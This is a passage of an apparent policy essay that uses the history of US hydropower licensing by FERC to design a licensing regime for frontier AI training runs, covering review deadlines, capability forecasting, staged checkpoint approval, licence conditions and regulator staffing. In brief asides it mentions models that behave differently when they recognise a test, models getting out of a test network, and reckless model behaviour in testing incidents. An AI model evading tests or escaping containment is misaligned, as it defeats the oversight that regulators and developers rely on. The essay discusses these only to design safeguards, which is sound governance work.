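| 5 years (mean original licence, 2021 study) | 63 times as long | 13 times as long | 10 | About 3,100 times |

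A review as long as a dam's would amount to a ban, since no developer would still want to train the model it had described by the time it was approved. The cost of preparing the application matters much less than the delay. Even the $39 million PacifiCorp spent on its application would be under 1% of the cost of the $7 billion of hardware at Colossus, while leaving the chips idle for three months could cost nine times as much.

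A 90-day review need not leave the chips idle, because the developer can file while it is still training its previous model. But a developer that starts a new run every six months would have to file only about three months into the previous one. If that run takes 145 days, the regulator will not yet have its final test results when the developer files, which are the best available evidence about the next model.

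The solution is to submit the file in two parts. The developer would send the security plan, compute budget and stopping rules 90 days before training starts, and the regulator would review them over the next 60 days. The developer would send the previous model's final results 30 days before training starts, and the regulator would decide within two weeks. That leaves the developer about two weeks to fix any problems.

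### Making the regulator decide on time

If Congress writes these deadlines into the statute, the dam record suggests they will have little force unless missing one has consequences. Between 1994 and 2000, FERC granted 83% of requests for extra time. It could have treated late conditions from other federal agencies as mere recommendations, but it rarely did, because it wanted to stay on good terms with them.

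The strongest consequence of a missed deadline is approval by default. Under the Clean Water Act, a state that does not act on a certification request within a year loses its right to decide on it, which happened in 21 of the 167 requests that FERC's staff examined. But many other cases ran for longer than a year, and states learned to restart the one-year period. The history of drug approval is another reason for caution. In 1938 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to block an unsafe drug. It raised the limit to 180 days in 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad (*Certified Safe*).

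Approving large training runs by default when the regulator misses its deadline would be reckless, because a staff shortage could let a dangerous run go ahead. Default approval is more reasonable for the smaller runs that need only a declaration. For a full application, the developer could instead ask a court to order a decision within two weeks.

A standing licence would save more time. The regulator might spend six months examining a developer's security, testing and stopping rules, and then let the developer start any run within set limits after 30 days' notice. FERC is considering something similar on a small scale. In *Docket No. RM26-3-000* (2025), it asked whether dam owners should be able to do some maintenance, repairs and upgrades without approval each time.

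The regulator might stop looking closely, and a run within the limits might then produce something unexpected. Congress could reduce this risk by limiting each new run to three times the compute of the largest model the developer has already tested, and by suspending the licence if any model shows a listed dangerous ability. At fivefold growth a year, a developer would reach the compute limit in about eight months and need another full review, which it could prepare for while still training under the old licence. A newcomer, with no licence to train under, would have to wait for the six-month examination to finish before its first large run, so the regulator should let newcomers apply before they have bought their chips.

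## Deciding whether to approve a project

Once an application is complete, the regulator needs a standard for approving or rejecting it. A dam must be "best adapted" to a comprehensive plan for its river. Congress has kept that phrase since 1920, but what the Commission must consider under it has changed a great deal.

### From power to scenery and fish

The original test covered navigation, water power and "other beneficial public uses". Congress explicitly added recreation in 1935. The Commission did not need a separate plan for the river. By the late 1980s it maintained that the whole record of a licensing case could serve as the comprehensive plan, so in effect it was judging each project against the file it had compiled on that project.

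For decades the Commission cared mostly about power and navigation. *Recreation and Aesthetics in the Public Interest* (Hooker, 2014) describes the main exception, a small dam proposed for the Namekagon River in Wisconsin. The project was well engineered and had financing and a ready market for its electricity. The Commission refused it in 1953 because the reservoir would have flooded a stretch of river prized for canoeing and bass fishing. The plant was easy to give up because its capacity would have been only 1.5 megawatts. A federal appeals court agreed that the power to grant a licence includes the power to refuse one.

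The next big fight over scenery was about a plant more than a thousand times larger. Consolidated Edison, New York City's electricity company, wanted to build the world's largest pumped-storage plant at Storm King Mountain on the Hudson River. The 2,000-megawatt plant would have cost an estimated $162 million. The Commission granted the licence in March 1965, and conservation groups and three towns sued.

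The Commission had said it must compare the plant with any available alternatives. In *Scenic Hudson Preservation v. Fed. Power* (1965), the Second Circuit found that the Commission had not done so. Alexander Lurkis, a former chief engineer of the city's gas and electricity bureau, was ready to testify that gas turbines could meet the same peaks in demand and save customers $132 million. The Commission rejected his evidence as too late, two months before it issued the licence. Apart from general statements by company officials, its only evidence on gas turbines was less than ten pages of testimony from a witness who had not studied the company's system.

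The court found similar gaps elsewhere. Nobody had seriously examined buying power from neighbouring utilities. Consolidated Edison estimated that burying the transmission lines would cost seven to twelve times as much as hanging them from towers. The Commission's staff thought this was too high, but the Commission accepted it because nobody had supplied another figure. It also refused to hear fishing groups who wanted to show that the plant's pumps would suck in the eggs and larvae of striped bass.

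The judges ruled that the Commission could not behave like "an umpire blandly calling balls and strikes". It had to find the relevant facts itself, including facts that neither side had presented. The judges did not decide whether the plant should be built.

The Commission held new hearings and licensed the plant again in 1970. The Second Circuit let the licence stand the following year, according to ELR's *Scenic Hudson Preservation Conference v. Federal Power Comm'n* (1971). Consolidated Edison eventually surrendered the licence in a settlement about fish at its existing plants. The fuller record did not change the Commission's decision, but the years spent compiling it gave opponents time to stop the plant through the settlement.

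### Whether to build at all

Two groups of power companies wanted to dam the Snake River at High Mountain Sheep, a mile above its junction with the Salmon River. The Secretary of the Interior first asked the Commission to wait for studies of how to protect salmon, then urged it to consider having the federal government build the dam. The Commission licensed one of the groups in 1964. It found no evidence that a federal dam would be better, and then refused to reopen the record to let the Secretary submit evidence on that question.

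In *Udall, Secretary of the Interior v. Federal Power Commission* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back to the Commission, and the dam was never built. The Court told the Commission to consider federal construction properly, and also questioned whether there should be a dam at the site at all. Eight dams already stood between the site and the ocean. The Commission had assumed that the river needed another one immediately, without finding that waiting, or leaving the river alone, would be worse for the public. The Court listed what the Commission should have examined, including future demand, other sources of power, wild rivers and the survival of the salmon.

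The Court's evidence included a projection that nuclear energy might supply about a third of total energy consumption by the end of the century, but in 2000 it supplied about 8% of American consumption. Deciding whether a project is needed requires forecasting conditions outside the project, which is often harder than forecasting how the project itself will perform.

Congress changed the test again in the Electric Consumers Protection Act of 1986. FERC must now give "equal consideration" to power and to energy conservation, fish and wildlife, recreation and other aspects of environmental quality. This means the same level of consideration, as *Hydropower Regulatory History* puts it, and FERC can still decide that the power matters more. According to a House report on the bill, careful consideration should sometimes lead FERC to refuse a new project. GAO found that the final regulations did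 not take effect until January 1992.

FERC began to refuse projects more often. In 1987 it turned down a 144-megawatt project at Kootenai Falls in Montana. The project would have cut the river's flow at the falls, which averaged 12,170 cubic feet per second, to as little as 750. The falls were sacred to the Kootenai people, and the reservoir would have covered one of the state's best trout fisheries. In 1997 FERC went further and ordered the Edwards Dam in Maine removed. According to the Sun Journal, this was the first time it had ordered a working hydroelectric dam dismantled over its owner's objection.

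### How often the answer was no

No complete count of refusals seems to exist. Hooker, who works for a group that defends wild rivers, writes that before the mid-1980s the Commission refused a new dam on its own initiative only once, at Namekagon. Elsewhere she makes this claim only about refusals on grounds of recreation and scenery, which is safer. She calls the refusals since the mid-1980s a handful, but her article names at least 14 from 1987 to 1997.

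FERC issued 371 licences and exemptions for new projects from 1987 to 1996, and 13 of the refusals Hooker names fall in those years. As a rough estimate, then, at least 3% of decisions were refusals. The true share was probably higher, since she was looking mainly for cases about recreation and scenery.

A low refusal rate can mean that the regulator approves nearly everything, or that bad projects are dropped before it has to rule. There is good evidence of the second. Projects at the preliminary-permit stage have high attrition rates, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *US Hydropower Development Pipeline Map 2026* (2026). Strict conditions also discourage developers. FERC licensed a one-megawatt plant on the Yantic River in Connecticut in March 1992 but reversed its decision in October, because leaving enough water in the falls all week would have made the plant unprofitable.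 Many developers presumably make the same calculation themselves and never apply.

But screening cannot explain Storm King or High Mountain Sheep. Both were large, damaging projects, and the Commission approved them without examining the main objections. Developers also drop projects that would lose money, whether or not those projects would benefit the public. Of the new licences and exemptions that FERC issued from 1980 to 1996, developers gave up about a third before building anything. The early record suggests that review was weak and that much of the screening was economic.

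An AI regulator's refusal rate would be even less informative, because a handful of frontier developers would file only a few applications a year. The regulator should also publish how many applications developers withdrew, which changes its staff required, and how many runs it stopped partway. Congress should be suspicious if the regulator approved 20 applications in a row without requiring any changes.

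### What to ask about a training run

A broad public-interest test would raise the same free-speech problem as the dam test. A narrower test would be whether the developer can keep the model secure, contain it during testing and stop the run, even if the model turns out to be as dangerous as it could reasonably be, given the evidence.

The two court cases suggest some additions. As at Storm King, the regulator should ask about alternatives, such as whether the developer could leave out data on dangerous viruses or train a smaller model that would do the same job. As at High Mountain Sheep, the answer should sometimes be "not yet", for example when a company's defences against theft are six months from completion. The regulator should also do some of its own testing, because a developer's results, like Consolidated Edison's estimate for buried cables, should not be accepted without checking.

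An open-ended search for alternatives would take too long, though. Five years passed between the first Storm King ruling and the second licence. Congress could limit the search to a short list, such as using less compute, using a safer dataset and starting later.

Projects that are acceptable when judged separately can also do unacceptable harm together. In the 1980s FERC studied how seven proposed projects in California's Owens River basin would together affect trout, streamside plants and scenery, and it refused three of them in 1988. An AI regulator might similarly find that any one of four companies could safely automate part of its research, but that if all four did so at once, nobody would have enough time to respond to a problem.

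Lawsuits are a weaker safeguard for training runs than for dams. In 1988 an appeals court cancelled FERC's licence for the Sayles Flat project in California because of poor environmental review. The developer replied that the project was already substantially complete, and the court suspended the licence instead. A 29-day training run would end before most courts heard any argument, so objections have to reach the regulator before it decides.

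### Judging a dam from its drawings

An engineer can say a lot about a dam that nobody has built. Laboratories have measured the strength of concrete, and drilling crews can bring up samples of the rock at the site. The main force on the dam is also easy to calculate. For each metre of the dam's length, still water pushes on a vertical face with a force of:

F = ½ × ρ × g × h²

Here ρ is the density of water, g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the water's depth. At a depth of 20 metres the force is about 1.96 million newtons, equal to the weight of 200 tonnes. If the dam's weight and its grip on the rock can resist 300 tonnes, it has a safety factor of 1.5 against sliding. If a flood raises the water to 22 metres, the force grows to 242 tonnes and the safety factor falls to about 1.24. In practice it would be somewhat lower, because water seeping under the dam also lifts it.

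Regulators sort dams into hazard classes by the harm a failure would cause, however unlikely that failure is, and they are stricter with dams in the higher classes. About 30% of the dams FERC regulates were high hazard in 2016, meaning that a failure could kill people or damage property, according to *Removing Obstacles to Dam Removal in the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's Regulation* (2024). The class helps determine the design flood, which is the largest flood the dam must survive. For dams in the highest class, this can be the probable maximum flood, an estimate of the largest flood that weather could reasonably produce in that river basin.

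These methods have limits. Oroville's spillway failed partly because the rock beneath it was weaker than the designers had assumed. The drawings are also little help in predicting how a dam will affect living things. At High Mountain Sheep, the Commission had no figures on how many young salmon would die in the turbines. Research cited by the Supreme Court found that between 10% and 55% of young fish made it out of one reservoir, depending on the year. The Commission could predict whether a dam would stay up, but it was used to approving projects without being able to predict their other consequences.

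### Forecasting a model's average performance

The closest thing AI has to the water-pressure formula is the scaling law for loss. A common form is:

L = a × C^(−b) + c

L is the loss and C is the training compute. The developer trains a series of small models, uses their results to find a, b and c, and then calculates the large model's loss. OpenAI said in its GPT-4 technical report (2023) that it had accurately predicted the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

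The formula assumes that the developer trains the large model in much the same way as the small ones. A new training method can change all three constants. METR measured a sudden acceleration in pretraining loss in 2026, which is a reason not to rely on an old trend. A developer can reduce the problem by training new small models with the new method.

A regulator also cares about what a model can do, rather than its loss. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), Bhagia and colleagues tried to predict the test scores of two larger models by training small ones with about 1% of the compute. They predicted the larger models' loss on each task, then converted it into a score. Their predictions were within 2 percentage points on four multiple-choice tests, but were off by an average of 6.9 points on four others. The method might do worse on a frontier model,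 because the larger target model took only roughly 4 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1/250 of the usual legal threshold.

Those may have been favourable cases. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing results and found that scores improved predictably with scale only 39% of the time. Seemingly minor changes to an experiment, such as a different validation dataset, could reverse the trend.

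Forecasts for the industry as a whole can be reasonably accurate. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale et al., February 2025) predicted that the best AI agents would solve 87% of a standard set of software problems by the start of 2026. The best published scores by then were around 81%. But this was a forecast of the best result from any company, whereas a regulator has to judge a particular model from a particular developer.

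### Forecasting a particular danger

A small error in predicting average performance can become a large error in predicting harm. Suppose a cyberattack takes 20 steps, the model must get every one right, and its chance of success is the same at each step:

| Success at each step | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Suppose an attack takes 20 steps, and a forecaster predicts that a model will succeed at each step 90% of the time when the true rate is 95%. An error of 5 points would be respectable for a benchmark, but here it makes the model about three times as likely to complete the attack as the regulator was told. In real attacks, a model can retry some steps and a single mistake may alert the defenders, but small errors still compound in any task with many stages.

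Dangerous abilities are also harder to measure. Testers cannot let terrorists try to make a weapon with a model's help, so they use substitutes such as exam questions and supervised laboratory tasks. Even tests of a finished model can be inconclusive. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter safeguards because its tests could not rule out that the model would give serious help to someone trying to make a biological or chemical weapon. A regulator with only a training plan to review will not be able to settle a question that the developer could not settle by testing the model.

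A model's capabilities also don't determine how it will behave. A perfect forecast of the Claude models' hacking scores would not have predicted their recklessness in the summer's testing incidents.

### Approving a run in stages

The regulator still has some evidence when deciding whether to approve a run before training. It can learn something from small models and partly trained ones, and a good deal from the developer's precautions.

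Dam engineers often build a scale model of a spillway and run water through it. They know from physics how to convert the model's speeds and forces to full size. An AI developer can likewise train small models on the planned data to test, with relatively little compute, whether removing certain biology papers makes a model worse at answering questions about viruses. If a small model is already dangerous, the regulator has a strong reason to refuse the large one. A harmless small model is much weaker evidence that the large one is safe, because there is no reliable way to predict the large model's hacking ability from the small one's.

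Tests on partly trained copies of the actual model, called checkpoints, provide better evidence. *Certified Safe* recommends considering such tests to find out how predictable and manageable a model's progress is. The regulator could approve the run only as far as the next checkpoint, and let it continue if the test results were close to the developer's forecast.

If a 10^26 FLOP run were tested after every tenth of its compute, as in the earlier example of a stopping rule, the model would already have reached the European Union's threshold by the first test. It would be better to test at 1%, 3%, 10% and 30% of the planned compute, so that each stage roughly triples the total. On 100,000 chips, the run would reach these points after about 7 hours, 21 hours, 3 days and 9 days. Pausing for three days at each of the last two tests would cost about $23 million in lost hardware value at a site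 like Colossus, or 0.3% of what the hardware cost.

Tests of a checkpoint can understate what the finished model will be able to do. Developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end of a run, which improves the model noticeably, and post-training improves it again. Testers should therefore put a copy of each checkpoint through a short version of both steps before testing it. They may still miss an ability, especially if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Someone could also steal a checkpoint's weights, so staged approval works only with good security from the first day.

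Before training, the regulator can judge the developer's precautions best, and a useful precedent is the design flood, which is the flood a dam must be able to survive. It is set near the worst plausible flood, and the dam's hazard class determines how near, so engineers do not need to know which floods will come in the next fifty years. Similarly, a regulator could take the top of the forecast range for a model's hacking ability, add a margin, and check whether the developer's test network would contain a model that good at hacking. If government experts acting as the model could get out of the network, the regulator would refuse the application until the developer had fixed the network.

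The weakness of this approach is that nobody has a century of records from which to estimate the worst plausible model. Rainfall has physical limits that meteorologists understand fairly well, while a new training method could produce a model far above the forecast range. Precautions designed for the top of that range would then be too weak, and the regulator would have to catch this at the checkpoints. If a developer is using a radically new method, the regulator should therefore approve a much smaller first stage.

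## Writing the conditions and setting the term

When the Commission approves a dam, it writes its conditions into the licence as numbered articles. Some apply to every project of a given type, while others concern a single dam, river or species of bat.

### The Red Rock licence

In April 2011 FERC licensed CRD Hydroelectric to add a 36-megawatt power plant to Red Rock Dam, which the Army Corps of Engineers already operated on the Des Moines River in Iowa. FERC's *Order Issuing Original Major License* (2011) adds about two dozen articles to a standard set.

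The standard articles come from FERC's *Terms and Conditions of License for Unconstructed Major Project Affecting Lands* (1975). They require the owner to build what FERC approved and to ask before making any substantial change. The owner can make minor changes without asking, but FERC can order corrections if a change reduces efficiency, materially raises costs or harms the environment. The owner must also give federal inspectors free access to the site.

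The added articles required CRD to stop for approval at several points. At least 90 days before construction, it had to show that it had the money to finish. At least 60 days before construction, it had to send final drawings to FERC's regional engineer in Chicago, and it could not start until the engineer authorised the work. It also needed its monitoring plans approved before it could run the plant. If the work put the existing dam in imminent danger, a Corps inspector could halt it immediately, and CRD could resume only when the regional engineer agreed that the problem was solved.

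Many of the operating conditions are easy to check. The river just below the plant must contain at least 5 milligrams of dissolved oxygen per litre. CRD must measure this continuously and report the results every year, and FERC can order changes if the results are poor. CRD must also follow the water releases that the Corps sets each day, and report any deviation within 10 days.

The licence also requires the licensee to pay annual charges, which cover FERC's administrative costs and the use of a government dam. FERC sets the amount under the regulations in force at the time, so the rates can change during the licence. In the 1920 Act, Congress also intended the charges to recover excessive profits until the states found their own way of doing so.

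FERC estimated that CRD's plant would cost about $9.6 million a year to own and run, and that its electricity would be worth $5.3 million in the first year. It left CRD to decide whether to accept the licence on those terms. An AI regulator should likewise let the developer judge whether a model will pay for itself.

### Conditions from other agencies

Other federal departments and the states can set some of the conditions in a FERC license. When part of a project is on a federal reservation, such as a national forest, a military base or tribal land, section 4(e) of the Federal Power Act lets the department in charge of the reservation set the conditions it considers necessary to protect it. Under section 18, the Secretary of the Interior or of Commerce can require fishways, which let fish get past a dam. States can add water-quality conditions.

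The leading case on section 4(e) is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Escondido Mutual Water Co. v. La Jolla Band of Mission Indians* (1984). According to the Hydropower Reform Coalition, a water company applied in 1971 for a new licence for a project whose canal crossed three reservations. FERC ruled that it could modify the Interior Secretary's conditions. The Supreme Court held that FERC must include the Secretary's conditions unchanged, but that the Secretary can set them only for reservations where part of the project stands. An appeals court can review whether the conditions are valid. The other agencies have no veto, as the Bureau of Land Management notes, and FERC can still refuse to issue the licence.

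The fish and wildlife recommendations that Congress introduced in 1986 have less force than the mandatory conditions. FERC must ask federal and state wildlife agencies for them and give them weight, but it can reject them if it follows a set procedure. In 2005 Congress weakened the mandatory conditions. According to the Hydropower Reform Coalition, any party can now demand a trial-type hearing on the facts behind a condition or propose an alternative that costs less or allows more power generation.

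At Red Rock, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service used ordinary comments, not the 1986 procedure, to ask CRD to make up for the fish that its turbines would kill. FERC's staff estimated that 88% to 95% of the fish passing through the plant would survive, and FERC refused the request. If the Interior Secretary had required a fishway under section 18, FERC would have had to include it or refuse the licence.

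An AI law could divide authority the same way. A government security agency probably knows more than a new AI regulator about how foreign spies steal files, so it could set binding conditions for protecting a model's weights. Other agencies could make recommendations, which the regulator would have to answer in writing.

### Fifty years of certainty

Section 6 of the Act limits a licence to 50 years and allows changes only by mutual agreement. In Section 28, Congress kept its right to amend the Act but promised that no amendment would affect a licence already issued.

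Swiger, Southwick and Mairs argue from these sections in *Paying for the Change* (1996) that a licence is a contract. They are lawyers making the dam owners' case, but the Commission took the same view in its first annual report, calling the licence a contract that neither the executive nor Congress could alter without the owner's consent. A 1919 Senate report explained why such a promise was needed, warning that the Act would be "useless if capital will not invest under it".

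Developers had finished eight dams under the 1906 and 1910 Acts, and by 2020 FERC had more than 2,500 under its jurisdiction. Secure licences presumably helped, although companies would have built many of those dams under any reasonably stable law to meet growing demand for electricity.

The Act originally set no minimum term, but since 1986 a new licence for an existing project has had to last at least 30 years. FERC used to give 30-year licences to non-federal projects that needed little new work, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Issues Policy Statement Extending License Terms Hydro Projects* (2017). FERC's *Policy Statement on Establishing License Terms for Hydroelectric Projects* (2017) made 40 years the default at non-federal dams. Projects at federal dams, such as Red Rock, normally get 50-year licences.

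The disadvantage of such long terms is that old standards stay in force. A dam licensed in 1950 could run until 2000 under conditions that the Commission wrote two decades before the Clean Water Act. Reopener clauses reduce this problem by letting the regulator revise conditions during the term. One of FERC's standard articles requires the owner to make reasonable changes for fish and wildlife whenever the Commission orders them after a hearing. Others let the Commission set rules on water releases or order the owner to add capacity if doing so makes economic sense. These orders are compatible with section 6 because the owner agreed to the reopeners when it accepted the licence.

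Reopeners seem to have been a weak substitute for a new review. The Hydropower Reform Coalition, which campaigns for healthier rivers, calls relicensing a "once in a lifetime" chance to restore them. It would have less reason to say so if FERC regularly used reopeners to update old licences.

### The government's right to buy the dam

The government's main protection against a permanent private claim to a river was recapture, its right to take over a project when the licence expired. It had to give two years' notice and pay the owner's net investment, which is roughly the original cost plus improvements, minus depreciation and certain reserves. Here is a simplified example:

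| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Original cost | $100 million |
| Improvements | + $20 million |
| Depreciation | − $70 million |
| Amortization reserve | − $10 million |
| Net investment | $40 million |

The government would pay $40 million for this dam even if it were worth $150 million. The owner funds the amortization reserve from profits. At Red Rock, after the first 20 years, half of any profits above a set rate of return go into the reserve. Congress exempted states and cities in 1953, so the government would have to pay them full value for their dams.

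The government has rarely, if ever, used this right, though there seems to be no published count. Congress would have to find the money, while the usual alternative, relicensing the same owner, costs the Treasury nothing.

The right to recapture has mattered more in a dispute over who pays when the public no longer wants a dam. In 1994 FERC announced that it could refuse a new licence and make the owner remove the dam. FERC read the takeover provisions as applying only if the government meant to generate power there itself. Swiger and colleagues objected that Congress had promised owners either a new licence on reasonable terms or compensation. They argued that if the public wanted a private dam removed, the government had to buy it first. A later case about a project in Washington State settled part of the dispute.

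### Eighty-six years at Cushman

In 1923 the City of Tacoma applied for a licence to flood 8.8 acres of national forest beside the North Fork of the Skokomish River. The land was a tiny part of the planned Cushman project, and the Commission then believed it needed to license only the parts on federal land. The 1920 Act let it waive almost every condition for a "minor part" of a project, except the 50-year term. The Commission granted the licence in 1924.

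The rest of the project was far larger. According to the D.C. Circuit's *City of Tacoma, Washington v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2006), Tacoma built two dams and two power plants and diverted nearly all of the North Fork's water into a pipeline. The Skokomish Tribe's reservation lies downstream.

Mary Pavel, a member of the Tribe and one of its lawyers, described the consequences in testimony to Congress (*Testimony of Mary J. Pavel*, 2022). The North Fork's salmon run disappeared. With less water to wash silt away, the main river's channel filled up, and the flow it could carry fell from about 18,000 cubic feet per second to 5,000. The river flooded about once every 1.3 years before the project and now floods on more than ten days a year. Repeated flooding has made 27% of the reservation's land useless.

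Tribal members sued Tacoma in 1930, but a federal court ruled that only the United States could represent the Tribe. Four years later, the Justice Department asked its local attorney to investigate. The attorney, who had represented Tacoma in cases about the project, advised against suing. The Interior Department had the power to protect the reservation but did nothing.

The D.C. Circuit doubted that the Commission would have imposed very different conditions in a full licence in 1924, because the Act then focused on development. But the Commission decided in 1963 that its licences should cover whole projects, and Tacoma still continued under its old licence until it expired in 1974.

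The project then ran for another 24 years on annual licences, which section 15 requires the Commission to issue until it reaches a decision. In 1998 FERC issued a 40-year licence that required Tacoma to leave up to 240 cubic feet per second in the North Fork. That is 30% of the river's natural average flow, if the Tribe's figure of 800 is right. FERC suspended the new licence while Tacoma and the Tribe challenged it in court.

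Tacoma argued that the conditions would force it to close the project, and that FERC had no power to do this. FERC itself estimated that the project would lose $2.06 million a year. The court rejected Tacoma's argument in 2006, holding that "reasonable terms" for a new licence need not allow the project to survive, especially as Tacoma had already recovered its investment and earned a good return. The judges left open whether FERC could make a former owner pay to remove a dam.

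The Tribe won a more important point about the Interior Department's conditions, which FERC had rejected because they missed a 60-day deadline by almost three years. The court ruled that FERC could not set a deadline for another department to use a power Congress had given it, and noted that FERC itself had taken 24 years to license the project. It also ruled that Interior could set conditions on the whole project to protect the reservation, even though only an access road and a power line stood on reservation land.

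The ruling led to a settlement in January 2009 that provided more water for the river, two hatcheries, fish passage, and the return of some land to the Tribe. FERC added the settlement to the licence in July 2010, and the licence now runs until 2048, according to Tacoma Daily Index's *Tacoma Power, Skokomish Tribe reach agreement on Cushman Dam*. By Pavel's count, Tacoma ran the project for 86 years without conditions to protect the reservation.

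Congress could avoid the worst of this in an AI law. A licence should cover the whole training run, including work at other sites and later fine-tuning. The developer should have to stop when the licence expires, because Tacoma benefited from every year of delay while its licence was renewed annually on the old terms. If a security agency can set binding conditions, the statute itself should give the agency a deadline, perhaps 30 days, since a court might not let the regulator impose one.

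### Conditions for a training run

The draft below covers a single training run of up to 6 × 10^26 FLOP. The numbers are illustrative, but a real licence would need equally specific ones. The last column gives the nearest condition in the Red Rock licence.

| Subject | Draft condition | Red Rock equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The developer trains one model at the listed sites. It starts only after an inspector confirms that the security measures work. | FERC's engineer authorises construction |
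| Weights | The developer encrypts every copy, including checkpoints, and keeps it on listed machines. At most 30 named people have access, and two must approve any transfer. | None |
| Tests | The developer tests copies at 1%, 3%, 10% and 30% of the compute, and at the end. It pauses at 10% and 30% until the regulator approves the next stage, with a decision due within three days. | Continuous oxygen measurements |
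| Stopping rule | The developer stops within an hour if a copy solves over half of the hacking tasks or gets out of the test network. Only the regulator can allow a restart. | Corps inspector can halt dangerous work |
| Internal use | Staff use the model only for testing until the regulator approves other uses. Helping to build another model needs its own approval. | No operation before FERC approves the monitoring plans |
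| Incidents | The developer reports a theft, an intrusion or an escape from the test network within 24 hours, and explains the cause within 10 days. | 10 days to report a deviation in water flow |
| Changes of plan | The developer needs approval for a new site, a new training method, specialised biological data, a stronger model's outputs or weaker security. It logs all other changes. | Approval for substantial changes |
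| Reopener | The regulator can revise a condition after a test or incident reveals a new risk. It gives seven days' notice, or acts at once in an emergency and holds a hearing within a week. | Standard articles on safety, fish and water releases |

The rule on weights has no equivalent in dam licensing because it guards against theft by copying, which isn't a risk for dams. The risk of theft is also why the reporting deadline is 24 hours. CRD has ten days to report a deviation in water flow, and in that time a thief could make thousands of copies of a model.

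Developers would probably resist the limits on internal use most, since they may want a new model mainly to speed up their own research. But a model that writes the company's code could weaken the security that other conditions depend on. The regulator could quickly approve low-risk uses, such as summarising documents on an isolated network, and take longer to decide whether the model may access the code that controls training.

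Like the standard dam articles, the draft separates substantial changes from minor ones, but it is more precise because it lists the changes that need approval. The developer would only have to record minor changes, such as fixing a software bug or replacing a broken chip.

The reopener should require new evidence of risk. Otherwise, a regulator could tighten a licence because officials disliked the developer, which would be nearly as exposed as the power companies were before 1920.

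### One run per licence

A dam owner needs decades to recover its investment and cannot move the dam if it loses its licence. An AI developer can use the same chips for another training run, rent them out, or use them to answer customers' questions. If Colossus's hardware lost its value evenly over five years, a 145-day run would use up about $560 million of that value, or 8% of what the hardware cost. That share is small enough for a developer to risk without a 50-year licence.

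Standards fixed for a long license term would also age much faster for AI than they did for dams. At fivefold growth a year, the largest training runs would use about 125 times as much compute after three years. Tests and security measures that were strict at the start might be badly out of date by then.

One licence per run is a sensible default. The licence could last until the regulator decides whether to allow the model's release, or until a year after the last approved training, whichever comes first. Even a standing licence for several runs should give each run its own compute limit, tests and stopping rule.

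The developer could no longer plan far ahead. It might sign a ten-year contract for electricity without knowing whether it could get permission for its next model, and lenders would charge more for that risk. Newcomers would suffer most, because they have less income from existing products to cover their debts if the regulator refuses permission. The regulator could reduce the uncertainty by publishing its standards a year before they take effect, and by changing a run's conditions only if a test or incident reveals a new risk.

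Congress should also state that an AI licence is not a contract. Swiger and colleagues cite decisions in which courts held the government liable for breaking its contracts, including one about a timber contract that the Interior Department ended early. A developer with a contractual right to finish training could threaten a similar claim whenever the regulator stopped a run, and that threat might make the regulator hesitate when the need to act was greatest.

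### Taking over a model

Recapture does not transfer well to AI. The government wanted to be able to reclaim dam sites because good ones are scarce, but a model occupies no public site, and other developers can train their own. The model would also be obsolete after two years' notice, and buying it would not eliminate any stolen copies. Paying only net investment would raise a Fifth Amendment problem.

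Section 16 of the 1920 Act is less famous but more useful. It lets the President take possession of a licensed project by written order when the safety of the United States demands it. The government can hold the project for as long as the President thinks necessary, and must then return it. It pays compensation for that period based on a reasonable peacetime profit.

An AI version of section 16 could let the government take temporary custody of a model's weights if, for example, spies had infiltrated the developer. But section 16 also lets the government use the project, for instance to make explosives. Copying that part would be dangerous because a president could declare an emergency to get control of a powerful model. The AI clause should therefore allow officials only to secure the weights or stop the model from running, and it should require a court to approve any custody longer than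 a few days.

The licence should also state what happens to a model that never gets approval for release. The developer could delete the weights, or keep them offline at its own expense and allow inspections. Congress had not said what should happen to a dam that nobody would license again, so dam owners and FERC were still arguing over who pays for removal more than seventy years after the 1920 Act.

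## Staffing the regulator and keeping it independent

Until 1930, the Federal Power Commission consisted of three cabinet secretaries who also had departments to run. According to TIME's *F. P. C. Troubles*, they met as a commission for about five hours a year.

### Borrowed staff

The 1920 Act let the Commission hire one person, an executive secretary, whose salary was $5,000 a year (notes in the U.S. Code's *Regulation of the Development of Water Power and Resources*). The first, O.C. Merrill, had to borrow the rest of his staff. *A Salute* (Moler, Ward and colleagues, 1995), a short history co-written by FERC's chair at the time, lists nine engineers, two draftsmen, three lawyers, two accountants, thirteen clerks and stenographers, and two messengers. Most came from the departments of the three cabinet secretaries who made up the Commission.

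Borrowing staff from other departments was cheap, and the Army and the Forest Service already had engineers who knew the rivers. But UCF's guide to the Commission attributes conflicting mandates to this arrangement, and an engineer on loan from the War Department presumably still depended on that department for promotion.

In its first annual report, the Commission asked Congress for permission to hire "a small organization of trained and experienced men". It had about $3,000 left of its first $100,000, so at that point it seems to have needed money less than the legal power to hire. Congress did not act until 1928. On 1 July of that year, 29 borrowed civilians became permanent employees, two fewer than Merrill had started with.

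The Commission's workload had grown in the meantime. By June 1931 it had issued 571 licences, of which 507 were still in force, including 109 for major projects. It then had 45 employees besides the commissioners.

### Checking what a dam had cost

The Commission's accountants had the hardest job. Every licensee had to file a sworn statement of its project's cost, and the Commission was supposed to check it. Two accountants working together for three months on each of the 109 major projects would have needed more than 27 years to finish.

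Where a state had no agency to regulate electricity rates, the Commission could set them, and it based them on the dam's original cost. The same figure determined whether the owner was making excessive profits and what the government would pay if it took over the dam when the licence expired. An owner who exaggerated the cost could therefore charge customers more for decades and then collect more from the Treasury.

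Power companies could exaggerate their costs in many ways, including by counting payments between companies with the same owner. According to TIME's *Utilities No More Water*, Charles Russell, the Commission's solicitor, struck $500,000 from the accounts of a company that wanted to build at Cumberland Falls in Kentucky. Half of it came from a stock transaction with other companies in the utility magnate Samuel Insull's group, and the other half was a promise to pay for a state park. Russell ruled that companies could count only money they had paid for construction, and could not add a percentage for management or financing. *TIME* put the inflated value (or "water") in the accounts of companies then seeking licences at about $500 million.

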